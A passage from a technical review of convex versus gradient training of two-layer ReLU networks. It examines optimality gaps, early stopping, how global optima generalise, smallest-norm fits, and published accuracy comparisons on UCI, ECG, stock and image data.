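These suboptimal points disappear if the network has a skip connection, an unpenalized term a₀x + b₀ that goes straight from input to output. Drabik and colleagues prove, for one-dimensional inputs only, that every stationary point is then globally optimal at any width, provided the data have at least three changes of label and meet a mild condition on where those changes occur. The proof uses the identity max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t. Reversing a unit so that it is on where it used to be off changes the network's output only by a linear function, which the skip connection can absorb, so a unit facing the wrong way is no longer an obstacle. With sufficiently weak weight decay, the same result holds for the logistic loss at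 every stationary point that classifies all the training data correctly. In this setting, adding the skip connection doesn't change the optimal functions.

### Gaps found in experiments

Pilanci and Ergen's smallest experiment has five points on a line, at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with targets 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1. They ran SGD from ten random starts with 8, 15 and 50 hidden units, and compared the results with the optimum of the full convex program. With 8 units, SGD got stuck at local minima, and more runs reached the optimum as the width increased. An optimal network for five points needs at most five units, so 8 were enough. For these data, the theorem rules out spurious valleys at 11 or more units, and possibly at fewer.

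With 50 points in a plane and 50 hidden units, most SGD runs ended only slightly above the optimum. A sampled convex program with 50 random patterns could also do better than SGD. Pilanci and Ergen could not compute the full optimum for a third experiment, which used 106 CIFAR-10 images with 100 features and networks of 12 units. The lowest objective there came from a sampled program that included both random patterns and those of the SGD-trained network. Including the trained network's patterns guaranteed a result at least as good as SGD's. The program could also use more than 12 units, so its lower objective may partly reflect a wider network.

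Mishkin and colleagues generated class labels from a random ReLU network with 100 units, then tried to fit them with SGD and with a convex solver. Four of ten SGD runs converged to suboptimal stationary points, while every run of the convex solver classified all the training data correctly. However, the convex program contained 100 random activation patterns plus every pattern that SGD had visited. The experiment therefore shows that SGD can miss a better network even after visiting its activation patterns, but it doesn't show that a convex solver would have found those patterns without SGD.

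A test in an ICLR Blogposts article favours gradient descent. It trained a network with 20 hidden units on 100 random ten-dimensional points whose targets were a linear function of the input. At each training step, the article's code built a convex program from the network's current activation patterns and solved it. At the start, the network's loss was 1 and the convex optimum for its 20 initial patterns was 0.1. By about step 175, gradient descent had reduced the loss below 0.1, which it could do only by changing patterns. After 300 steps, the 20 units shared five patterns.

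Linear targets make poor initial patterns especially costly. If w is the vector of coefficients, two units can fit the targets exactly, since

w·x = max(0, w·x) − max(0, −w·x).

These units need one specific pattern and its opposite, and 20 random draws are very unlikely to include either. Gradient descent, however, can turn its units towards them. The test therefore shows a weakness of sampling a few patterns at random. It doesn't conflict with the theorem on stationary points, which concerns the patterns at the end of training.

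Mishkin and colleagues stress that SGD converges to different stationary points, some of them poor, whereas Kim and colleagues start from the observation that local gradient methods find nearly optimal weights. These experiments fit both claims, since the clear failures come mostly from networks with few units relative to their data, and the gap to the global optimum shrinks as the width grows. None of the experiments computes a dual bound for a network trained on a full image data set, so the gap for such networks is unknown.

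### Early stopping

Practitioners often stop training before the network reaches a stationary point, either because they have used up their computing budget or because the error on held-out data has stopped improving (early stopping). Part of such a network's optimality gap is unfinished descent, which longer training or a better step size can remove. The rest is the difference in loss between the stationary point it was approaching and the global optimum, and only this part results from non-convexity.

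Comparisons with convex solvers often don't distinguish between gradient training getting stuck and being stopped too early. In Bai and colleagues' MNIST experiment, SGD's training loss was far above the interior-point solver's, but SGD ran for little more than a minute, so the difference does not show that it was stuck.

One contribution to the unfinished part is easy to calculate. Balancing the two layers of every unit leaves the network's function unchanged and lowers the objective by

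(β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖ − |αⱼ|)².

With very small steps, gradient descent reduces the imbalance ‖uⱼ‖² − αⱼ² only through weight decay, at a rate of 2β. With β = 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, reducing it by a factor of 2.7 takes about 50,000 steps. If training stops earlier, the network can have a clear optimality gap that rescaling the weights once would reduce without changing its predictions.

One can estimate the rest of the unfinished part by solving the convex program for only the stopped network's patterns, as ICLR Blogposts did at every step. This program has at most one pattern per hidden unit, so it remains manageable even when the full program is far too large. Its optimum shows how much the network could still improve without changing patterns, and any further improvement requires new ones.

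## What kind of predictor the global optimum is

Premise 3 of the argument for convex training is that a lower training objective gives a better or more reliable model. Theory supports this in some settings and contradicts it in others, depending largely on the noise in the targets, the strength of weight decay, and the definition of a global optimum.

### Where test error comes from

Let R(f) be the expected error of a predictor f on new data. Four predictors matter here: the best possible predictor f*, the best network of the permitted kind f°, the global optimum on the training data f̂, and the network f̃ that training actually returns. The error of f̃ beyond the unavoidable minimum is

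R(f̃) − R(f*) = [R(f°) − R(f*)] + [R(f̂) − R(f°)] + [R(f̃) − R(f̂)].

The bracketed terms are the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors from Bach's bound. Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet used this split in 2007 to study how far an optimiser should run when computing time is limited. A global optimum removes only the optimisation error, which can be negative because f̂ minimises the training objective and not R. A network whose training stops short of the optimum may therefore predict better than the optimum.

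For example, training a gated ReLU network with ten features, 20 fixed activation patterns and no weight decay is ordinary least squares with 200 coefficients. Suppose the true function is one of these networks, so the approximation error is zero, and the targets contain noise of variance 1. With 1,000 training points and linearly independent columns, the estimation error at the training inputs averages 200/1,000 = 0.2.

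Suppose the solver stops when the mean squared training error is still 0.001 above its minimum. In least squares, this excess equals the mean squared difference between the solver's predictions and the optimal ones, so they typically differ by about 0.03. If the optimum's estimation error is 0.2, the unfinished fit's error is between 0.17 and 0.23, so running the solver to the end can raise or lower the error by at most 0.03. Four times as much data would cut it by 0.15.

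### Three meanings of a global optimum

The literature applies the term to three different objects:

- A *zero-loss fit* is any setting of the weights that fits the training data exactly. It is a global optimum of the loss without weight decay.
- A *smallest-norm fit* is a zero-loss fit with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.
- The *optimum at a chosen β* minimises the loss plus weight decay. This is what the convex program computes.

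For squared loss, the optimum at β approaches a smallest-norm fit as β shrinks to zero. Zero-loss fits in general can be very different. Take a network with one-dimensional inputs that fits its data exactly, with neighbouring training points at x = 1 and x = 2, and add three units:

100 max(0, x − 1.4) − 200 max(0, x − 1.5) + 100 max(0, x − 1.6).

The three units sum to zero everywhere except between 1.4 and 1.6, and their sum reaches 10 at x = 1.5. Adding them raises the prediction at 1.5 by 10 and leaves the training loss at zero. Weight decay rules them out because they add at least 400β to the objective without improving the fit.

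### Zero loss without a penalty

Gradient training can reach zero-loss fits that generalize poorly in realistic networks. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made several copies of each CIFAR-10 training image, blanked out random pixels and gave every copy a random label. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, to fit these labels, then continued training it on the original images with the correct labels. Plain SGD reached 100% training accuracy both from this starting point and from an ordinary random one, but test accuracy was only 56.0% after the random-label training, compared with 84.8% from the random start.

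Adding weight decay during the training on correct labels raised test accuracy from 56.0% to 83.2%, and using momentum instead raised it to 89.0%. Unlike weight decay, momentum leaves the objective unchanged and affects only the path the optimizer takes through the weights, so networks that fit the same data perfectly under the same objective can differ by 33 points in test accuracy.

Perhaps such bad fits are rare, and most zero-loss fits predict well. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this idea, known as the volume hypothesis, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). Instead of using gradient descent, they drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly, and found test accuracy comparable to SGD's. According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the network had over 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and had to fit between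 2 and 32 images from two classes. Larger training sets are impractical because a random classifier fits n two-class examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, about one in four billion for n = 32. The slides also note that the comparison matches networks by training loss, and that SGD would do much better without this matching.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the result to SGD's initialisation. Initial weights between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so once every training example is classified correctly, the loss and its gradient are almost zero and SGD stops near its random start. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, guessed networks averaged 82.8% test accuracy and SGD from this start averaged 83.6%. With a standard, smaller initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. Smaller weights don't help guessing, because rescaling a layer doesn't change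 any predicted class. Widening the network improved SGD's test accuracy but made little difference to the guessed networks.

Two theoretical results differ on how well guessing generalises. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study matrix factorisation, in which several weight matrices combine into one that must match a low-rank target on a limited set of measurements. For linear and tanh units, they prove that guessing becomes no better than ignoring the data as the width grows. The entries of the combined matrix approach independent normal variables, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix. Gradient descent from a small start still finds the target in the linear two-layer case. As depth grows, however, guessing becomes nearly perfect for linear units and a rank-one target.

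Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider ReLU networks of width W and depth D with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can compute the target function, a random zero-loss fit is wrong on a share of new inputs of order at most

wdWD/n,

up to logarithmic factors. The small network can be extended to a large one in many ways that barely change its function, and these extensions fill far more volume than the bad fits do. But the bound increases with W, so for a fixed number of training points it is empty once the network is wide enough. It therefore does not conflict with the result on wide matrix factorisations. With w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 3, n must be well above 3,000 before the bound excludes anything.

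### Recovering a planted model

Weight decay allows much stronger results. Zeger and Pilanci's tutorial connects convex training with compressed sensing, where a lasso recovers a signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of random measurements. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) extend this idea to networks in *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model*. They generate the targets with a small "planted" network and ask when the smallest-norm fit is that network.

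Suppose the planted network is a single ReLU unit with weights w* of length 1, output weight 1 and activation pattern D*. For smallest-norm fits, the dual constraint is |λ·max(0, Xu)| ≤ 1 for every u of length at most 1. Choose

λ = D*X(XᵀD*X)⁻¹w*.

Then XᵀD*λ = w*, so the planted unit is exactly at the limit. Any other unit stays strictly below the limit if

‖XᵀD_jD*X(XᵀD*X)⁻¹w*‖ < 1 for every other pattern D_j.

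This is the neural isometry condition. If it holds, the planted unit is the only smallest-norm fit, apart from split copies of it, no matter how many hidden units the trained network has.

Whether the condition holds depends on the data. The table lists how many points Wang, Hua and colleagues need when the inputs are random normal vectors with d features. Some of their networks have a skip connection, here a linear term that weight decay penalises like the other units. Others have a normalisation layer, which rescales each unit's vector of training outputs to a trainable length.

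| Planted function | Trained network | Points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | With skip connection | n > 2d |
| One ReLU unit | With normalisation | n > 2d |
| Two ReLU units at right angles | With normalisation | About 4d, in simulations |
| Three ReLU units at right angles | With normalisation | About 6d, in simulations |
| One ReLU unit | Plain | Proof only for n → ∞ with d fixed |

For one planted unit and a normalisation layer, the probability of failure is at most exp(−(n − 2d)²/(6n)). With n = 400 points and d = 100 features, this is less than one in ten million. The plain two-layer network has the weakest guarantee.

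When the targets are a linear function plus noise, Wang, Hua and colleagues prove that the optimum for a network with both a skip connection and normalisation is still purely linear if β lies within a certain range. A smaller β lets extra units fit the noise, while a larger one suppresses the linear function too. If the targets are scaled so that their noiseless part has length 1 and the noise has length 0.05, the range is about 0.51 to 0.95. At the lower end, the theorem guarantees only that the distance between the fitted and true values on the training data is at most 0.59. Most of that allowance is needed because a penalty strong enough to exclude the extra units also shrinks the linear function. The range narrows to a single value when the noise reaches 1/14 of the signal's length. The theorem also requires at least 1,024 points per feature.

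These theorems describe the global optimum rather than the result of gradient training. Wang, Hua and colleagues also trained networks of n + 1 units with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. The test error changed most sharply near n = 2d, roughly as the theory predicts, but the distance to the planted weights showed no clear transition, which they attribute to local minima.

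### One-dimensional inputs

With one-dimensional inputs, one can describe the optimal function without assuming a planted network. Suppose that weight decay doesn't apply to constant terms, as is common in practice. After rescaling, every unit is a hinge, max(0, x − t) or max(0, t − x), that bends at a point t called its kink. The inner product of the dual variable λ with a hinge's training outputs is linear in t between neighboring training points and, because the network has a free constant term, constant beyond the outermost ones. Its largest absolute value therefore occurs with t at a training point, so it is enough to check hinges with kinks there.

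Training then reduces to an ordinary lasso with two hinges per training point,

minimise ½ ‖Az + c − y‖² + β Σⱼ |zⱼ|,

where the columns of A hold the hinges' outputs and c is an unpenalised constant added to every prediction. For 1,000 points it has 2,000 hinge coefficients and no cone constraints. Drabik and colleagues credit Ergen and Pilanci with a similar finite list of hinges for classification with the hinge loss. Apart from extreme cases, the penalty is β times the total change in the function's slope. The optimum is thus a piecewise linear function that balances fit against bending.

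Take inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 with targets 0, 1, 1 and 0, and β = 0.1. One optimal network is

0.9 − 0.8 max(0, 1 − x) − 0.8 max(0, x − 2),

which rises to a flat top between 1 and 2. Its training predictions are 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is 0.02 and the penalty 0.16, for a total of 0.18. The residuals (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1) satisfy the dual constraints and give a lower bound of 0.18, so no network does better.

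But the network

1.3 − 0.8 max(0, 1.5 − x) − 0.8 max(0, x − 1.5)

has the same training predictions, the same penalty and the same objective. It has a peak instead of a flat top, and predicts 1.3 at x = 1.5, where the other network predicts 0.9. The lasso returns the flat top because it only includes kinks at training points. Both networks are global optima of the original training problem, and the data don't favour either of them.

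Penalising the units' constant terms breaks this tie. A unit that changes the slope by s at a kink p then adds |s|√(1 + p²) to the penalty instead of |s|. For the same training predictions, the penalty is now 2.92 for the flat top and 2.88 for the peak. This difference of about 1% determines whether the prediction at 1.5 is 0.9 or 1.3.

### Smallest-norm fits to noisy targets

This preference for peaks becomes harmful when a network fits noisy targets exactly. If the outer inputs in the example are moved to 0.99 and 2.01, a line through the first two points has slope 100, and a line through the last two has slope −100. With penalised constant terms and a free skip connection, the smallest-norm fit extends both lines until they meet at x = 1.5, where it predicts 51, even though all four targets are 0 or 1. Joining the points with straight segments would predict 1 there, with a penalty only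 1.2% higher.

*Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) proves that such spikes dominate the squared error when the inputs are random and the targets noisy. As the number of training points grows, the mean squared error of the smallest-norm fit grows without limit, while the mean absolute error stays within a constant factor of the noise level, with probability approaching 1. A tall spike needs a closely spaced pair of training points on each side, and the chance of one taller than H falls roughly as 1/H². This keeps the average height finite but not the average squared height, which is why only the squared error diverges. Evenly spaced inputs have no such close pairs, so both errors stay bounded.

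By contrast, Joshi and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, the optimum converges to the true function when β is chosen to balance training error against the size of the weights. Both this predictor and the previous one are global optima of their own training problems, but with enough data this one has the lowest possible squared error, while the previous one's error is unbounded. The choice of β can therefore matter far more than any remaining optimality gap.

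Spikes do less damage in classification, where the predicted class depends only on the sign of the output. Drabik and colleagues describe all smallest-norm classifiers for one-dimensional inputs with labels 1 and −1, under the same mild conditions on the data as before. Wherever neighbouring training points have different labels, every such classifier runs in a straight line exactly through both points. Its kinks lie only within stretches of points that share a label, and they always bend the function to keep it on the correct side. There are in general infinitely many such classifiers if constant terms are unpenalised, but exactly one if they are penalised. That classifier has the fewest possible kinks, with one in each stretch except the first and last.

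All these classifiers therefore predict the same classes. Each one changes sign halfway between two neighbouring points with different labels, and nowhere else. This is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training point. The global optimum is therefore just as sensitive to noisy labels. If 10% of the training labels are flipped at random, about 10% of new inputs have a nearest neighbour with a flipped label, and the classifier misclassifies most of them even if the true classes are separable.

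Drabik and colleagues also show that the optimum at a very small β is more restricted than a smallest-norm fit. With logistic loss and unpenalised constant terms, all kinks within a stretch must lie between two particular neighbouring inputs. Most smallest-norm fits break this rule, so they are not limits of optimal networks as β shrinks to zero, even after rescaling.

### Optimal networks that disagree

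Ties between global optima also occur with higher-dimensional inputs. Mishkin and Pilanci's *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) showed that the solutions of the full convex program form a polyhedron, a set defined by linear equations and inequalities. This is because squared loss is strictly convex in the predictions. If two solutions made different predictions on the training data, their average would have a lower objective, so all solutions must make the same training predictions and have the same residuals.

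The residuals, in turn, fix the direction of every non-zero block. A block can be non-zero only if some unit of length 1 in its cone reaches the dual limit β. If two different units in the same cone reached it, their average would have the same inner product with the residuals but a length below 1. Lengthening the average to 1 would then push its inner product above β, which the dual constraint forbids. Solutions can therefore differ only in the lengths of their blocks. If the training outputs of these candidate units are linearly independent, the lengths are unique too. Otherwise there may be a continuum of solutions.

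Wang, Hua and colleagues' planted linear function is an example with more features. If x·w* ≥ 0 at every training point, the linear function x·w* and the single unit max(0, x·w*) have the same training outputs and the same penalty. With between d and 2d random normal points, some such w* usually exists, and both functions are then smallest-norm fits. On new normal inputs, x·w* is negative half the time, and the ReLU unit outputs zero there. Its mean squared error is therefore half that of always predicting zero, while the linear function has no error. The ReLU unit has a large estimation error despite its optimality gap of zero.

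Such a tie is unlikely for a target chosen before the data, because x·w* is non-negative at all n points with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Wang, Hua and colleagues prove that without such a tie, the linear function is the unique optimum, even when n is between d and 2d.

Ergen and Pilanci write that initialisation, batch size and step size have no effect on the final model in convex training. This is guaranteed only if the optimum is unique. If several networks are optimal, every correct solver reaches the same objective value, but the starting point and the algorithm can determine which network it returns.

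### When a lower objective means a better predictor

Lowering the training objective F at a fixed β tightens the standard bounds on a network's test error. These bounds increase with the mean squared training error, which is at most 2F/n, and with the sum of the products ‖uⱼ‖ |αⱼ|, which is at most F/β. But a network with a tighter bound may still have a higher test error than one with a looser bound.

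To compare the test errors themselves, let Δ be the largest difference between training error and test error for any network under consideration. If network A's training error is lower than B's by more than 2Δ, then

test error of A ≤ training error of A + Δ < training error of B − Δ ≤ test error of B,

and A is the better predictor. With a smaller difference, either could be better. For networks with bounded weights and outputs, Δ typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 times as much data makes the comparison ten times as sharp.

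Large optimality gaps can pass this test. A network that gets stuck without a unit it needs, like the one in the two-point example that outputs zero for all negative inputs, can have a training error far above the optimum no matter how many data points there are. Lowering the objective by the last 1% will rarely change the training error by more than 2Δ. In the example with a spike of 51, a slightly higher norm gives a more sensible function.

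Without noise, and when the neural isometry condition holds, the planted function is the only smallest-norm fit, so the global optimum recovers it exactly. With noisy targets, how well the global optimum predicts depends on β. The right β can't be chosen by comparing objectives, because reducing β lowers the minimum of the training objective or leaves it unchanged, even when the resulting network predicts worse. Practitioners therefore choose β by measuring the error on held-out data.

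## Test accuracy of convex and gradient training compared

An experiment testing whether a lower training objective gives better predictions should vary only the objective value. Convex and gradient training would use the same kind of network, with the same width, β and amount of tuning, and the results would include the training objective and test accuracy for both. Each of the main comparisons departs from this design in at least one way.

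| Comparison | β | Convex side | Gradient side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishkin and colleagues, ReLU networks, 20 UCI data sets | Tuned separately | Up to 2,500 random patterns | As many units as the convex solution |
| Mishkin and colleagues, gated networks, 20 UCI data sets | Tuned separately | Up to 5,000 random patterns | The same gates |
| Mishkin and colleagues, gated networks, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Tuned separately | 5,000 or 4,000 random patterns | The same number of gates |
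| Ergen and Pilanci, heart signals | 0.005 for both | Probably sampled | 50 units |
| Ergen and Pilanci, 90 UCI data sets | 0.001 for both | Not stated | Several widths |
| Ergen and Pilanci, images | 0.001, but different penalties | 4,096 or 512 sampled patterns | 4,096 or 512 units |
| Zeger and Pilanci, stock exchange | Same range for both | Sampled, given the number of inputs | Width not stated |

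### ReLU networks on 20 data sets

Mishkin and colleagues compared the methods on 20 UCI data sets, choosing β for each method by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. For Adam and SGD they also chose among seven step sizes, so they tried 70 settings for each, compared with ten for the convex solver. They then trained networks with each method five more times on the full training set and reported the median accuracy on separate test data.

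The convex ReLU networks were more accurate than networks trained with Adam on 7 of the 20 data sets, equally accurate on 4 and less accurate on 9. Compared with networks trained with SGD, they were more accurate on 10, equally accurate on 2 and less accurate on 8. The median difference in accuracy between convex training and Adam is zero. Convex training is 2.2 percentage points more accurate than Adam on average, but only because of one data set, cardiotocography (recordings of fetal heart rate), where Adam scored 36.5%, SGD 88.9% and the convex network 89.9%. On the other 19, Adam is more accurate by an average of 0.5 points.

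Many of these wins and losses are differences of only a few test examples. The accuracies on the statlog-heart data are all multiples of 1/54, which suggests a test set of 54 patients. For a test set that size, the standard error at 80% accuracy is more than 5 percentage points. Adam's lead on the ecoli data, 82.1% to 80.6%, is one example out of 67.

Apart from Adam's failure on cardiotocography, the two differences that are hardest to attribute to chance both favour Adam. On the car data, with about 350 test examples, Adam scored 94.8% and the convex network 87.8%. On page-blocks, with about 1,100 test examples, Adam scored 97.1% and the convex network 94.0%. The sampled patterns may explain these differences, since the convex solver can't switch to better ones as Adam can. On page-blocks, the convex gated program, which had twice as many patterns and no cone constraints, reached 96.8%.

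As complete training procedures, the two approaches reach about the same test accuracy. Mishkin and colleagues conclude the same, and add that the convex solvers took a fraction of the training time. The results don't show which approach reached the lower training objective. Mishkin and colleagues report only accuracies for these runs, and because β was tuned separately for each method, the two may have been minimising different objectives.

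### Gated networks on the same data

The gated comparison isolates the effect of the optimiser better. Convex and gradient training used the same gates, so gradient training could not end up with better or worse patterns. The only remaining non-convexity comes from the product of the two layers' weights.

The convex solver beat Adam on 11 of the 20 data sets, tied on 2 and lost on 7, with an average lead of 0.9 points. The individual differences are larger than this average suggests:

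| Data set | Gated, convex | Gated, Adam | ReLU, convex | ReLU, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 89.9 | 83.8 | 87.8 | 94.8 |
| abalone | 63.8 | 58.7 | 66.2 | 65.3 |
| page-blocks | 96.8 | 92.1 | 94.0 | 97.1 |
| magic | 86.9 | 82.9 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| statlog-heart | 79.6 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| ringnorm | 69.8 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.3 |
| contrac | 45.9 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 54.4 |

Adam and SGD came within two points of each other on 17 of the 20 gated problems, even where the convex solver was far from both. A likely explanation is that both gradient methods stopped well short of the optimum. Stopping short limits how closely a network fits its training data, which lowers test accuracy if the network still has something to learn and raises it if the rest is noise. This could explain the mixture of large gains and large losses, but it remains a guess without the training objectives and the chosen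 values of β.

The car data also allow a rough comparison of the effects of changing the optimiser and changing the model class. Replacing Adam with the convex solver raised the gated network's accuracy by 6.1 points, while keeping Adam but letting the units learn their own activation patterns raised it by 11.0. The second comparison was not perfectly controlled either, because the ReLU and gated networks had different numbers of units.

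### A lower objective at the same β

Mishkin and colleagues' cone-decomposition experiment on 28 UCI data sets tests premise 3 more directly, although they designed it for a different purpose. They fixed β at 0.01, sampled 1,000 patterns, and compared ReLU networks obtained by decomposing gated solutions with direct solutions of the sampled ReLU program.

If both methods use the same patterns, the decomposed network is a candidate solution to the direct program, so an accurate direct solution must have an objective at least as low as the decomposed network's. The penalties differ by a factor of about 5 to 390. If a lower objective at a fixed β reliably gave better predictions, the direct solutions should predict much better.

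The direct solution was more accurate on 9 data sets, tied on 4 and less accurate on 15, and averaged 1.2 points worse. Decomposition itself had little effect on accuracy. The decomposed network scored the same as the gated network it started from on 21 data sets, higher on 6 and lower on 1.

The test sets are small, and β = 0.01 was not tuned for accuracy. Where that value is too high, minimising the objective more fully can shrink useful parts of the model. Even so, a very large reduction in the penalty did not visibly improve test accuracy. Much of the inflated penalty comes from pairs of units whose outputs almost cancel, and on these data the cancellation evidently held on new inputs too.

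Two other experiments show a benefit from convex training when gradient training gets stuck. The first is Mishkin and colleagues' synthetic problem, in which four of ten SGD runs ended at suboptimal stationary points. The problem had 250 training and 250 test examples with 50 features, and another ReLU network generated the labels. The four stuck networks failed to fit the training labels and were less accurate on the test data than the convex solution. The labels had no noise and the trained network was of the same kind as the one that generated them, so any training error meant there was more to learn. This makes the problem the most favourable case for premise 3.

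The second, by Ergen and Pilanci, covers 90 UCI data sets with fewer than 5,000 examples each. Both methods minimised squared loss with β = 0.001, and SGD's step size was chosen by grid search. Convex training performed better on test data when SGD's networks were narrow, and the gap closed as their width increased. This matches the shrinking optimality gap in the training-loss experiments. In the narrow cases, though, convex training's advantage may come partly from using more units than SGD had.

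### Two forecasting tasks

The strongest published cases for convex training are forecasts of time series from a few recent values. Ergen and Pilanci trained networks to predict the next voltage in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, from the previous three. They used 66% of the 2,393 examples for training and the rest for testing. With SGD, they trained a network of 50 hidden units in batches of 100, at several step sizes.

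With the same β, no SGD run matched the convex solution's training objective, and the convex network's test predictions followed the signal more closely. This outcome is likely with about 1,580 training points and only three inputs. Training error is then a good guide to test error, so a network that fits the training data clearly worse will usually predict worse too. The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because Ergen and Pilanci plot the predictions without giving a test error.

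The convex solver also probably did not solve the full program. With three inputs, 1,580 points allow up to 2.5 million activation patterns, which would mean 15 million variables and nearly 8 billion constraints. Storing one number for each constraint would take about 63 gigabytes, and the computer had 50. The solver therefore probably used a sample of the patterns, which was evidently enough to beat SGD. The convex solution could also contain more than 50 units, and the comparison does not include Adam.

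Zeger and Pilanci also forecast trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange. The 15 inputs are the logarithm of volume, the return of the Dow Jones index and the logarithm of volatility at each of the past five time steps. They used 4,276 training points and 1,770 validation points, and ran both Adam and SGD with momentum from five random initialisations at each value of β they tested between 0.0001 and 0.1.

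The convex networks had the lowest validation error overall. Plotting the error against β is useful because it separates the effect of the optimiser from that of the penalty. The results again appear only as a plot, whose vertical scale runs from a mean squared error of 0.6 to 0.775, so the differences are moderate at most. Zeger and Pilanci don't give the width of the networks or the step sizes, and the plot has no linear model as a baseline. A practitioner would also use the validation points to choose β, and there is no separate test set.

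The convex approach suits data with few inputs and thousands of examples, because random patterns then cover more of the useful directions than they would for images. But even with only 15 inputs, the stock exchange data allow on the order of 10⁴⁰ patterns, far too many for the full program, so the convex curve must come from a small sample of them.

### Images

Mishkin and colleagues also tested gated networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each gate vector had random entries on one 3 × 3 patch of the image and zeros elsewhere. These are the test accuracies, in per cent:

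| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex solver | 97.6 | 56.4 |
| SGD | 97.2 | 54.3 |
| Adagrad | 97.5 | 54.2 |
| Adam | 98.0 | 50.1 |

Adagrad is an older gradient method that, like Adam, adapts each weight's step size. The convex solver ranks second on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10. Its 2.1-point lead over SGD on CIFAR-10 is about three standard errors for a test set of 10,000 images.

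The gradient methods had little tuning, however. The search covered only step sizes of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and on both data sets it selected the largest for SGD and the smallest for Adam and Adagrad. It did not include 0.001, Adam's usual default. A wider search might have narrowed or closed the gap on CIFAR-10. Adam's β on CIFAR-10 was also 100 times larger than the convex solver's, so the two were not minimising the same objective. SGD beat Adam there by 4.2 points, a larger gap than the one between SGD and convex training.

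Ergen and Pilanci report larger gains for ReLU networks. Their table gives the highest test accuracy, in per cent, that each method reached on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten:

| Input and training method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, logistic regression | 40.8 | 83.9 | 9.4 |
| Pixels, gradient training | 54.2 | 90.0 | 20.0 |
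| Pixels, convex training | 56.9 | 90.6 | 26.8 |
| Patch features, gradient training | 77.7 | 92.6 | 47.7 |
| Patch features, convex training | 81.6 | 93.3 | 53.9 |

Convex training has the higher test accuracy in every comparison, but the two methods trained different models. For problems with several classes, Ergen and Pilanci changed the penalty on the second layer so that the convex program splits into a separate problem for each class. Each class then has its own two blocks of weights for every pattern. With 4,096 patterns, 3,072 pixels and ten classes, the convex model for CIFAR-10 has about 252 million variables, while a network with 4,096 hidden units has 12.6 million weights. On CIFAR-100, where convex training gained most, the ratio is nearly 200 to 1. The group penalty may set many blocks to zero, but the convex model still had far more capacity.

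Convex training was not guaranteed to reach a global optimum either. To handle data of this size, Ergen and Pilanci replaced the cone constraints with a mild penalty for violating them, then minimised the penalised objective with SGD, Adagrad or Adam, again choosing step sizes by grid search. A block can remain outside its cone under such a penalty, in which case the model is no longer exactly a ReLU network.

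The choice of patterns also mattered. On CIFAR-10, patterns from random convolutional filters, each covering a small patch of the image, gave much better results than patterns from ordinary random vectors. Both versions are convex programs with the same number of patterns, so the improvement comes from a better set of candidate units. A guarantee of global optimality applies only within a given set and cannot improve the set itself.

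### The optimiser and the architecture

The patch features in the last two rows of the table show how much the input representation matters. To build them, Ergen and Pilanci cut 400,000 random 6 × 6 patches from the images, normalised them and clustered them with k-means. They described each image by how close its patches were to the cluster centres, pooling the results over neighbouring positions. This step uses no labels and works with either convex or gradient training.

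On CIFAR-10, replacing pixels with patch features raised accuracy by 23.5 points with gradient training and by 24.8 with convex training. Switching from gradient to convex training added 2.7 points on pixels and 3.9 on patch features, even with the larger convex model. The features therefore raised accuracy six to nine times as much as the change of training method did.

Deeper convolutional networks learn such features from the data. Liu and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, without momentum or weight decay, and it reached 84.8% test accuracy. This is 28 points above the best convex result on raw pixels and 3 points above the best with patch features. Large convolutional networks and vision transformers pretrained on other images exceed 99%. On this task, using a better architecture with an ordinary optimiser raises accuracy far more than improving how a two-layer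 network is optimised.

### Random forests and support vector machines

Mishkin and colleagues also compared their convex networks with two standard methods for small data sets: random forests, which average many decision trees, and support vector machines (SVMs), which find the boundary that separates two classes with the widest margin. They tested SVMs with a linear boundary and with a curved boundary from a radial basis function (RBF).

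At least one of the two convex networks, gated or ReLU, had the highest accuracy on 14 of 18 two-class UCI data sets, including three ties. On the 20 further data sets in an appendix, the convex networks led on only 5 and tied on 5. Over all 38, they were best or joint best on 24.

The scoring favours the convex networks because Mishkin and colleagues report the best test accuracy from five random restarts, which uses the test data to select the run, and because either of two convex models could take first place. The comparison with forests and SVMs evaluates two-layer networks as a type of model. Networks trained with Adam might have done equally well, so the comparison provides no evidence about global optimality.

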